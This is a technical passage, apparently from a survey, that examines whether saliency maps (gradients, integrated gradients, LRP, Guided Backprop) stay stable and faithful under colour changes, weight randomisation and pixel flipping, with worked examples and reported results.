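- For one common type of normalisation, relevance passes back unchanged.

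Suppose attention adds two terms, 0.5 × 4 = 2 and 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5, and their sum of 0.5 has a relevance of 0.5. The epsilon rule gives the terms relevances of 2 and −1.5. Each is split equally between the attention weight and its value, so the first pair get 1 each and the second pair get −0.75 each. If the −3 became −3.5 and the sum's relevance stayed at 0.5, the sum would fall to 0.25 and the first term's relevance would double to 4. Cancellation can therefore cause the same problem in attention as in a convolution under the epsilon rule, although a fall in the sum's relevance would again offset some of the change.

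Few measurements exist of LRP's stability on transformers. The HiLRP test on Swin-T used only shifts that suit that network's attention windows. For colour changes, Binder and colleagues found that averages of LRP maps generally settled faster than averages of gradient maps on Swin-V2-Tiny. Neither result covers rotation or scaling, and the unstable AttnLRP map in the DAVE paper gives some reason for caution.

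## Changes of brightness and colour

A change in brightness or colour should not alter the saliency map. If the change doesn't affect the classifier, the chain rule shows which maps stay the same. The gradient map is unchanged in the simplest cases, but input times gradient can change even though nothing is wrong with the classifier.

### Adding and multiplying by a constant

Suppose a classifier gives the same score after we add a constant c to every pixel value, so that f(x + c) = f(x) for every image x. Taking the gradient of both sides gives

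∇f(x + c) = ∇f(x).

The gradient map is the same for both images. Input times gradient becomes

(x + c) · ∇f(x) = x · ∇f(x) + c · ∇f(x),

which is the old map plus c times the gradient map.

For example, the score 2x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − x₄ does not change if all four pixels become brighter by the same amount. For the image (0, 0, 0.6, 0.2), input times gradient gives (0, 0, 0.6, −0.2). Adding 0.4 to every pixel changes this to (0.8, −0.8, 1, −0.6), and the two maps have a correlation of only 0.70. In the first map, the first two pixels have values of zero because they are black, although they have the largest gradients.

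Multiplying every pixel by a positive constant a has the opposite effect. If f(ax) = f(x) for every image x, then ∇f(ax) = ∇f(x)/a. The gradient map is only rescaled, which doesn't affect Pearson correlation, and input times gradient doesn't change at all, because the factors a and 1/a cancel. For example, the score x₁/x₂ has gradient (5, −10) at the image (0.4, 0.2), and input times gradient is (2, −2). Doubling both pixels halves the gradient and leaves the product unchanged.

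Contrast changes usually both scale and shift the pixel values. Software stretches or compresses the values around a middle value m, so that x becomes m + a(x − m). If the classifier's output is unaffected, its gradient is only divided by a, while input times gradient gains an extra term, m(1 − a)/a times the original gradient map.

Multiplying a photograph's pixel values by a constant rarely just multiplies the network's inputs by that constant. Torchvision's standard recipes, which Tětková and Hansen used for training, subtract about 0.45 from each pixel value and divide by about 0.225. Multiplying the pixel values by 1.2 therefore multiplies each input by 1.2 and then adds about 0.4, so the extra term in input times gradient returns.

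### Comparison with the measured scores

Tětková and Hansen measured an S score of 0.468 for the gradient when brightness changed. The score would be about 1 if brightness had no effect on the classifier, so the slopes of their network must have changed considerably. Input times gradient scored 0.330, and the extra term can account for most of the difference between the two scores.

The largest brightness change was 95 of 255 levels, or about 1.7 in the normalised units that the network receives. If the normalised pixel values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and are unrelated to the gradients, a shift of c multiplies the correlation by 1/√(1 + c²). This factor averages 0.77 over the tested range, which gives a rough estimate of 0.468 × 0.77 = 0.36, not far above the measured 0.330.

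Integrated gradients also multiplies by the photograph's distance from a reference image, and the reference image stays the same when the photograph becomes brighter. It scored about 0.19 higher than the gradient for both hue and saturation, but only 0.01 higher for brightness.

Tětková and Hansen used the ImgAug functions AddToBrightness, AddToHue and AddToSaturation, which each change one property of the colours and convert the result back to red, green and blue. The effect of a brightness change depends on the colour space. In YCrCb, which stores brightness separately from colour, adding 95 raises all three channels by 95. In HSV (hue, saturation, value), it raises the largest channel by 95 and scales the other two in the same proportion, which differs from pixel to pixel.

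The derivation also fails when pixel values are clipped. If all channels rise by 95, every value above 160 becomes 255, and two photographs that differ only in those bright areas can become identical. A classifier that gave the same score before and after the change could not use the lost detail, just as it could not use corners that a rotation pushes out of the frame.

Hue changes move each pixel's colour around the colour circle. In HSV, this leaves the pixel's largest and smallest RGB values unchanged, so the photograph does not become brighter overall and input times gradient gains no large extra term. This fits the nearly identical scores for gradients (0.442) and input times gradient (0.443).

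Rotating the hue by 120° moves values between the three colour channels, so a pixel changes from (200, 100, 50) to (50, 200, 100). If this doesn't affect the classifier, its gradients move between channels in the same way. Comparing the saliency maps channel by channel would count this as instability, but comparing each pixel's sum or largest absolute value across the channels would not.

Saturation is harder still to account for, because changing it can affect the gradients differently from pixel to pixel. Suppose a change halves the distance of each channel from the pixel's average, and the classifier's output is never affected by this change. A pixel with gradients (0.5, −0.5, 0) then gets (1, −1, 0), while one with (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) keeps its gradients. The sum over the channels stays the same at both pixels, but the largest absolute value doubles at the first. Some of the measured instability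 may therefore come from how the software combines the channels.

### Two networks that compute the same thing

The derivation requires that the change not affect the classifier. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) guaranteed this by changing the pixel values and adjusting the network to cancel the change.

A unit in the first layer computes w·x + b. If every image has a constant m added to it, the unit's new bias should be b − w·m, because

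w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b.

All later values and the gradients then stay the same. Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A second network received the same digits with values from −1 to 0. Both were 98.3 percent accurate and gave the same output for every digit.

For example, a single unit with weights (2, −1) and no bias outputs 0.8 for the image (0.5, 0.2). In the second version, the image is (−0.5, −0.8) and the bias is 1, so the output is still 0.8.

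| Method | Values from 0 to 1 | Values from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Input times gradient | (1, −0.2) | (−1, 0.8) |
| Integrated gradients, reference of zeros | (1, −0.2) | (−1, 0.8) |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | (1, −0.2) | (1, −0.2) |
| LRP, basic rule | (1, −0.2) | (4, −3.2) |

The tests on digits followed this pattern. Gradients and Guided Backprop gave identical maps for the two networks, while input times gradient did not. Integrated gradients gave identical maps with a black reference but not with a reference of zeros. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method whose maps it averaged.

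Kindermans and colleagues treat LRP's basic rule as a special case of deep Taylor decomposition, which scores each unit's inputs relative to a reference point. The basic rule uses zero as the reference point, and it failed the test of adding a constant to the inputs. A related method, PatternAttribution, passed because it chooses the reference point from the covariance between a unit's inputs and its output in the training data, which does not change when a constant is added to the inputs.

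All three LRP composites in Tětková and Hansen's comparison would avoid this failure, provided that the user updates the limits in the box rule. The two networks differ only in their pixel values and first-layer biases, so the same relevance reaches the first layer in both. At that layer, the flat rule ignores the pixel values. The box rule uses only their distances from the lowest and highest possible values. These distances stay the same because the limits shift by the same constant as the pixels.

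Passing this test is only weak evidence that a method is stable under brightness changes in photographs, where nobody adjusts the biases. EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat would pass it as easily as EpsilonPlusFlat, yet was far less stable under brightness changes. No published experiment explains why the gap between them is so much larger for brightness than for hue.

### Choosing the reference image

A black reference also fails if the added value differs between pixels. Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to every digit and again adjusted the biases. The pattern appeared in the maps from input times gradient, LRP's basic rule, and integrated gradients with either reference.

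They then designed the added image to produce a map s of their choice. Adding m = s/∇f(x) − x to the image x makes input times gradient equal to s. They used a drawing of a cat as s and limited m to values between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit remained visible. Of the methods that assign shares of the output, only PatternAttribution did not show a cat in its explanation of the digit.

The cat example shows that a map can contain a picture unrelated to the prediction. Somebody has to add the same carefully chosen image to all the data and correct the network for it, so this would not happen by accident. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a person would notice a cat in an image, but might miss a similar manipulation in a model for sound or text.

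*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) argues that the comparison between the two references is unfair because the black reference moves with the data while the reference of zeros stays fixed. Shifting the zeros by the same constant restores the original map. The algebra supports this for any added image m, including the cat, since (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) lists this property among the axioms for integrated gradients and illustrates it with temperature. If a model that takes Fahrenheit is rewritten to take Celsius, and its input and reference are converted too, the scores do not change.

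The digits can be understood in the same way. A reference of zeros is a black image in the first encoding and a white image in the second, so the digit is compared with different images and we should expect different maps. The objection is strong for integrated gradients, whose users can choose the reference, but it is no defence of input times gradient or LRP's basic rule, where the reference is always zero.

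Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data in a way that cancels the shift. Subtracting each image's own average would cancel a uniform change of brightness, except where pixel values are clipped. Normalising with Torchvision's fixed constants would not, because they are the same for the original photograph and the brighter one.

### Why recolouring does less damage than movement

All eight methods in Tětková and Hansen's comparison had a higher average S score for photometric changes than for geometric ones. Gradients averaged 0.42 and 0.17, integrated gradients 0.55 and 0.26, and EpsilonPlusFlat 1.00 and 0.81. The only clear exception among the individual results was that EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat was slightly less stable under brightness changes than under any of the three geometric changes.

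One reason is that comparing the maps of a recoloured photograph and its original requires no realignment, so interpolation cannot blur a finely textured map or shift its details.

The other reason is that the bird stays in the same position relative to each of the network's strides and pooling windows, so any grid pattern in the gradient falls on the same parts of the bird in both maps. Most of the winning positions in max-pooling also stay the same. These patterns can raise the correlation without showing what the network uses.

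Gradients remain far from stable because ReLUs can still switch on and off. Consider a filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour and has a bias of −0.2. For pixel values of 0.7 and 0.4, its output before the ReLU is 0.1. Adding a constant to both pixels does not change this output, but halving the contrast lowers it to −0.05 and switches the unit off. A filter whose weights do not add up to zero also reacts to brightness. At the edges of the photograph, even a filter that compares neighbouring pixels reacts, because the padding stays the same when the image gets brighter.

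Tětková and Hansen matched the ranges of the two kinds of change by the drop in probability, so the two are only roughly comparable. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) instead keeps only pairs of images with the same prediction, so that a change of class cannot be mistaken for a fault in the map. In conditions flagged in the paper's supplement, fewer than 0.1 percent of the pairs remained after this filtering.

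### Averaging maps over random colour changes

Some medical and scientific applications run a classifier on several recoloured copies of an image and average the predictions. The saliency maps can be averaged too. In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025, presented at CVPR in June 2026), Binder and colleagues studied how many copies such an average needs to converge.

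Their starting point is Hoeffding's inequality. If a pixel's score always lies within a range of width r, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, its average over m random copies is within

r √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

of its expected value. The narrower the range, the fewer copies are necessary.

For LRP with the alpha-beta rule in a network of n layers, and a total relevance of 1, Binder and colleagues prove that r is at most

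- 1 if β = 0, which is the plus rule
- 2ⁿ⁻¹(1 + 2β)(1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹ if β is greater than 0.

Neither bound depends on the size of the weights, because the LRP rule divides relevance into shares. The corresponding bound for gradients contains the product of the weight norms of all layers. Doubling every weight in a 50-layer network without biases would multiply the gradient by about 10¹⁵ and leave the LRP shares unchanged.

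The bounds do not depend on the weights, but they are loose. With β = 0 and 100 copies, the formula guarantees with 95 percent probability that a pixel's average is within 0.14 of its expected value. A total of 1 spread over the pixels of a 224 by 224 image gives an average score of only 0.00002.

With β = 1, the bound is 3 · 4ⁿ⁻¹, or about 10³⁰ for 50 layers. It is this large partly because the proof is loose, since the formula approaches 2ⁿ⁻¹ instead of 1 as β approaches zero. But the worst case does grow exponentially, because the total of the absolute values can triple at each layer and reach 3ⁿ.

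The experiments are more informative about ordinary images. Binder and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks: ResNet50, EfficientNetV2 small and the transformer Swin-V2-Tiny. They made copies of each photograph, randomly changing brightness by up to 12.5 percent, contrast by up to 50 percent, saturation by up to 20 percent and hue by up to a tenth of the colour circle. For each photograph, they averaged the saliency maps over two separate sets of copies and measured the Euclidean distance between the averages.

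The table shows the median distance for squared gradients divided by the median distance for LRP on ResNet50. A ratio above 1 means the LRP averages were closer together.

| Comparison | 25 copies | 50 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, original scale | 1,247 | 1,509 | 1,796 |
| β = 1, original scale | 193 | 234 | 279 |
| β = 0, normalised | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| β = 1, normalised | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

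The ratios above 1,000 mostly reflect the scale of the maps. If one method's scores are 600 times as large as another's, the distances between its average maps are also 600 times as large, even if the maps are equally stable. Normalisation, which gives every average map the same length, lowers the ratios for β = 0 by a factor of about 600.

The supplement to the 2026 version gives different figures. On the original scale, the ratios for ResNet50 are about 3,600 to 3,760 for β = 0 and 314 to 322 for β = 1. After normalisation, they are 2.0 to 2.1 for β = 0 and 1.5 for β = 1. These normalised ratios barely depend on the number of copies m, as expected if the random error of both methods shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. A ratio of 2 then means gradients need about four times as many copies for the same precision.

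In the same supplement, the normalised ratios for the other two networks were between 3.0 and 4.2 for β = 0 and between 1.6 and 2.5 for β = 1. LRP's advantage under colour changes is therefore modest but consistent for these two rules. With random pixel noise on ResNet50, however, the normalised ratio for β = 1 was 0.5, so the gradient averages were closer together than the LRP averages.

The normalised comparison favours methods whose scores are never negative, such as squared gradients and the plus rule, because even unrelated maps then overlap to some extent. Maps with β = 1 have both positive and negative scores and lack this advantage, so their ratio of 1.5 is better than it looks. Input times gradient is at the same disadvantage, and its normalised distances on ResNet50 were more than five times those of LRP with β = 0.

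The gamma rule did much worse in the newer figures. With γ = 1,000, the normalised ratio on ResNet50 was 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 2.1 to 2.8 in the 2025 version. Binder and colleagues also tested a self-tuning variant, lifted gamma, which had a ratio of 2.0. The gamma rule's stability under colour changes thus seems to depend heavily on how it is set up.

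## Whether a stable map describes the model

A saliency map can be stable under some changes without containing any information about the classifier. For example, a round blob in the centre of the frame stays the same when the photograph is darkened or rotated about its centre. The output of an edge detector is nearly as stable, because edges move with the object, and it too is computed without a classifier.

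An unstable map can be correct if the network uses different parts of the two images. COSE's sensitivity score would detect the blob but would not help here, because the predicted class is the same in both images.

Researchers therefore test faithfulness separately, mainly in two ways. They remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and check whether the prediction gets worse, or they replace the network's learned weights with random values and check whether the map changes.

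### Pixel flipping

Pixel flipping removes pixels in order of saliency and records how quickly the class probability falls. Tětková and Hansen turned pixels black, starting with the most salient, and divided the probability at each step by the original probability. Their score is the area above the resulting curve for the first 20 percent of the pixels, as a share of the largest possible area.

Suppose the probability of the correct species falls from 0.8 to 0.4 when 10 percent of the pixels are black, and to 0.2 at 20 percent. The ratios to the original probability are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Connecting them with straight lines gives a score of 0.44. If the probability never fell, the score would be 0.

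For ResNet50, Tětková and Hansen plotted the flipping score against each method's average S over all six kinds of change. Guided Backprop had the highest average S, 0.93, and Deconvolution had 0.71, but both had low flipping scores. Tětková and Hansen attribute the low scores to image recovery.

All three LRP composites had high flipping scores, and Tětková and Hansen place them in the best corner of the plot. This placement overrates EpsilonGammaBox, whose average S of 0.64 was below deconvolution's. EpsilonPlusFlat, with an average S of 0.91, had the best combination of stability and flipping score.

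Other studies use two closely related tests. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order, so a low score is good. The insertion test, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it, starts from a baseline such as a blurred image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first. If the map is faithful, the prediction should recover quickly.

### What flipping can miss

The probability may fall because an image full of black dots looks unlike an ordinary photograph, not because the missing pixels were important. Binder and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add that different replacements give different results. Turning pixels black, for example, hardly changes a crow, even if the network uses its black plumage to recognise it.

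Redundant evidence causes another problem. If a network can recognise a bird from either its bill or its feet, blackening the bill alone has no effect, so a map that correctly ranks the bill first gets no credit until the feet are blackened too.

The choice of replacement may explain why two studies disagree about Guided Backprop. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Binder and colleagues swapped the 30 square patches with the highest average saliency for the same patches from a blurred copy. The patches were 8 or 15 pixels wide, and the tests covered three convolutional networks. Guided Backprop and several forms of LRP did substantially better than gradients, input times gradient and integrated gradients.

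Both studies therefore support LRP, but Guided Backprop did well in one and poorly in the other. Blurring removes edges and texture, which Guided Backprop maps tend to highlight, and leaves flat areas almost unchanged. A map from an edge detector might do well in the blurring test for the same reason. Running an edge detector through both tests would show how well a map can score without depending on the network.

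Deletion scores can also be better than chance when the model has learned nothing. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt and colleagues replaced all the weights of a ResNet34 with random values. The saliency maps from this network still did slightly better than random noise on the deletion test. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the network's architecture contributes to the score.

Tětková and Hansen flipped pixels only in the original photographs, so their scores do not show whether a map should have changed after a rotation. A more direct test would run pixel flipping on the rotated photograph twice, once in the order given by its own map and once in the order given by the original photograph's map, rotated to match. If the probability fell faster with the rotated photograph's own map, the change in the map would probably reflect a change in what the network used.

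### Randomising the weights and the labels

For the weight-randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues took a trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, and replaced its weights with random values in 17 steps, from the output down to the first layer. They computed new maps after each step. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change substantially.

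Randomising the trained weights changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps but left the Guided Backprop maps almost the same, even when no trained weights remained. With input times gradient and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps of randomisation, but the signs of the scores changed. The rank correlation of the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, while the correlation of their absolute values stayed much higher.

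The outline remains because both methods multiply by the pixel values. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied one image by two unrelated random vectors, the products still looked alike.

Convolution can also produce outlines without any training. In a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter and a ReLU and then adds up the results, the gradient at each pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. The pattern of active units is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, and the gradient changes with it.

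The second test randomises the labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of small images of digits and clothing, then trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks were no more accurate than chance. Their gradient maps differed greatly from those of networks trained on the correct labels. The Guided Backprop maps also changed, but they still had positive scores over most of the digit, so a viewer could easily mistake them for a sensible explanation.

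Adebayo and colleagues discuss LRP mainly by noting that its epsilon rule is similar to input times gradient. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, tested LRP directly on a VGG16. The structure of a bird remained visible in the maps after they randomised several blocks of layers.

Their remedy keeps a pixel's positive score for the predicted class only if no other class gives that pixel a higher score, and keeps a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. When the weights are random, each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes is equally likely to give a pixel its highest or lowest score, so more than 99 percent of the map should become blank.

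The altered maps therefore pass the randomisation test almost automatically, so passing it is weak evidence that the pixels they keep for a trained network are the right ones. Gupta and Arora themselves call for less disruptive tests.

### Why a faithful map may survive partial randomisation

Binder and colleagues, several of whom helped develop LRP, agree that a map should depend on the network's weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. Their proof about SSIM shows that noise alone can make maps look very different. They also argue that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact.

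Binder and colleagues kept the trained layers of a VGG16 up to layer 12 and randomised the rest five times. The LRP maps continued to highlight details such as facial features, a hat and the outline of a fish, while the surface of a lake and areas of grass stayed unimportant. A faithful map of the altered network should show the same areas as unimportant, because if the early layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the later layers cannot respond to it either, whether or not they are random.

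Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolution in a ResNet34, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated, and the LRP map barely changed. The part of the map that came through the randomised convolution changed considerably, but the part that came through the skip connection was larger and stayed nearly the same.

Strong signals also tend to remain strong, so bright areas of the feature maps usually continue to dominate the result. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a randomised unit, and every value in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. By the theorem of Binder and colleagues, the second group has only about a 3 percent chance of making the larger contribution to a positive output.

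In a separate analysis of averaged LRP maps, Binder and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the bounds on pixel scores under the alpha-beta rule do not depend on the size of the weights. This seems incomplete, because high scores can move to other pixels even when the range of values is fixed.

These arguments support maps that survive partial randomisation, but they do not explain why a map should stay the same after every layer is randomised, as Guided Backprop's did.

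### Revised randomisation tests

The choice of photographs may also affect the outcome. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld argue that the original tasks confound the results. If a photograph shows one bird on a plain background, the maps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight the bird, because the photograph contains little else.

The revised test combines several objects, or parts of objects, in one image, so only some of the content is relevant to a class. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that Guided Backprop passes this test. The result shows that its maps can depend on the weights, but the evidence that they barely changed on ordinary photographs remains.

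Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used a "smooth" version of the test that averages maps over 50 noisy copies of an image before comparing them and randomises the network from the first layer upwards. Averaging made gradient-based maps more similar before and after randomisation, while LRP with the plus rule and Guided Backprop hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet18, so noise accounted for only a small part of the gap.

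Their "efficient" version does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into bins and computes the entropy, which is higher when the values spread more evenly over the bins. The test score is

(entropy after randomisation − entropy before) / entropy before.

For instance, an increase from 2.0 to 2.5 gives a score of 0.25. Hedström and colleagues treat a higher score as better because they expect the map of a fully randomised network to be less orderly. In this version, Guided Backprop ranked above the gradient-based methods, the reverse of the 2018 result.

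That reversal should be interpreted cautiously, because this entropy ignores where the values are. Shuffling a map's pixels leaves its entropy unchanged, so a map could highlight completely different parts of the bird and still score 0. Gradient maps are also noisy to begin with, which leaves less room for their entropy to rise.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are, by checking whether their results stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the efficient version scored between 0.55 and 0.74 in different settings, and the original between 0.52 and 0.69. No attribution method was best across all the networks and datasets. Every method's maps changed somewhat under randomisation, so all passed a simple yes-or-no test, but no method's maps changed nearly as much as Hedström and colleagues would expect from a perfectly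 faithful method.

Researchers still use the original test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which introduces a variant of LRP, randomises the last three dense layers of a VGG16 as a complementary check and acknowledges the criticism. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026) treats the weight and label tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative.

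### What remains of the criticism

The case against Guided Backprop remains strong because its maps look almost the same for a trained and an untrained network. Even if the maps mark the same part of a bird before and after a rotation, they cannot show that the trained network used that part both times. The maps do depend slightly on the weights, and the result of the blurred-patch test suggests that they can mark areas whose texture matters to the network.

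Gradients legitimately pass the randomisation test because they are the slopes of the network's score and so must depend on its weights. But the large changes in gradient maps during this test do not make them better explanations than LRP, since noise can produce the same result. Gradients also describe only the effect of tiny changes to a pixel, while flipping and blurring make large ones, which may be why gradients did poorly in the blurred-patch test.

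The main problem with integrated gradients and input times gradient is how people view the maps. The signed scores depend on the network's weights, but a heatmap of their absolute values can show the outline of the photograph whatever the network has learned.

LRP is easier to defend, because a faithful map should keep some of its structure when part of the network stays intact. It also scores well on pixel flipping, which shows that it tends to find pixels that affect the prediction. But rank-one convergence remains a concern, because the evidence for it does not depend on randomising the weights.

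Good flipping scores are compatible with convergence, because in a photograph of a single bird, the pixels that matter for the correct class may be the same ones that activate the early layers most strongly. Photographs with two objects would be a harder test. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for each class should rank that animal's pixels first, both before and after a rotation.

### Training for consistent maps

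All the methods so far leave the classifier unchanged. Another approach is to train a classifier so that its maps follow the image. In 2021, Wang and Wang built a model whose explanations move with the image. The model is self-interpretable, meaning that it produces explanations as part of its own design. Tětková and Hansen object that this approach requires a specially built model, whereas post-hoc methods work with existing ones.

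GC (Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2021) and CGC (Pillai and other colleagues, 2022) add a consistency term to ordinary training. Both schemes originally used Grad-CAM maps.

Jiao and colleagues argue that agreement between unfaithful maps proves little and is a poor training target, so they replaced Grad-CAM with a search that measures how the output responds to different parts of the image.

The search divides the image into regions and starts from a black image. At each step, it adds the region that most improves a combined score with three parts:

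- the probability of the predicted class when only the selected regions are visible
- the network's overall confidence in what it sees in those regions
- one minus the probability of the predicted class when the selected regions are removed.

It stops when the selected regions alone give the predicted class a probability of at least 0.7. For the bird, the head might raise the probability to 0.5 and the wing then to 0.72. The result is the ordered list "head, wing".

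Training then applies a geometric change, such as a flip, to both the image and this list. At each step, it adds a penalty unless the corresponding region outscores the other candidates by a set margin. It adds a second penalty if the complete set of regions no longer gives a high enough probability. Jiao and colleagues use these penalties only for images that the network classifies correctly and confidently, and only when the selected regions are small enough. They apply them in only one of every 20 training steps, which keeps an epoch on ImageNet to 5.4 hours, compared with 2.6 hours for ordinary training.

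The table shows their results for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on 100 ImageNet classes. They reproduced GC and CGC with Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method suited to transformers.

| Training | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.60% | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.136 |
| GC | 91.94% | 0.14 | 0.427 | 0.100 |
| CGC | 92.60% | 0.13 | 0.410 | 0.313 |
| Jiao and colleagues | 93.32% | 0.27 | 0.684 | 0.052 |

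Besides the gain in stability, insertion rose by 52.1 percent and deletion fell by 62.2 percent. Both also improved on the larger ViT-L/16.

Part of the gain in stability may come from smaller regions. The measure takes the regions from before and after a flip and divides the area they share by their combined area. If the combined area exceeds two thirds of the image, it multiplies the result by the share of the image left uncovered. The baseline's average region covered 55 percent of the image. Two regions of that size with an overlap of 0.5 would together cover 73 percent, so the penalty would reduce their score from 0.5 to 0.13.

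After training, the average region covered about 31 percent, although other tables in the paper give 24 and 37 percent. Two regions of 31 percent can never trigger the penalty. A version trained with only the confidence part of the score reached a stability of 0.25 with regions that still covered 55 percent, so closer agreement probably contributes too.

The insertion and deletion results are similarly ambiguous. Jiao and colleagues used the same search to compute them, and training had taught the network to recognise objects from a few visible regions on a black background. The insertion score could rise because the network had become better at this task, even if the search had become no more faithful.

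The improvement was much smaller with Grad-ECLIP than with the search. On ViT-B/16, a measure of how much of the map falls inside a box around the object rose from 0.551 to 0.683 with the search and from 0.740 to 0.750 with Grad-ECLIP.

Accuracy on transformed images is more independent evidence because measuring it does not involve a saliency map. Jiao and colleagues tested two convolutional networks on cropped, warped, shrunken and rotated ImageNet photographs, with rotations of 15, 30 and 45 degrees in either direction. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

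| Network | Unaltered | Crop | Rotation | Warping | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | −0.12 | +0.03 | +0.69 | +0.63 | +0.85 |
| ConvNeXt-B | −0.30 | −0.13 | −0.16 | +0.79 | +0.82 |

The average gain on transformed images was 0.55 points for ResNet50 and 0.33 for ConvNeXt-B. Training for consistent evidence seems to help slightly with warping and scaling, but its effect on rotation differs between the networks.

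The older schemes also improved accuracy in a related test. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, ViT-B/16 reached 36.6 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, 38.8 with GC, 39.1 with CGC and 40.9 with the new method. CGC achieved more than half of the new method's gain without making the regions found by the search any more stable. This weakens the claim that only faithful maps are useful for such training, but supports the view that consistent maps and robust predictions are separate achievements.
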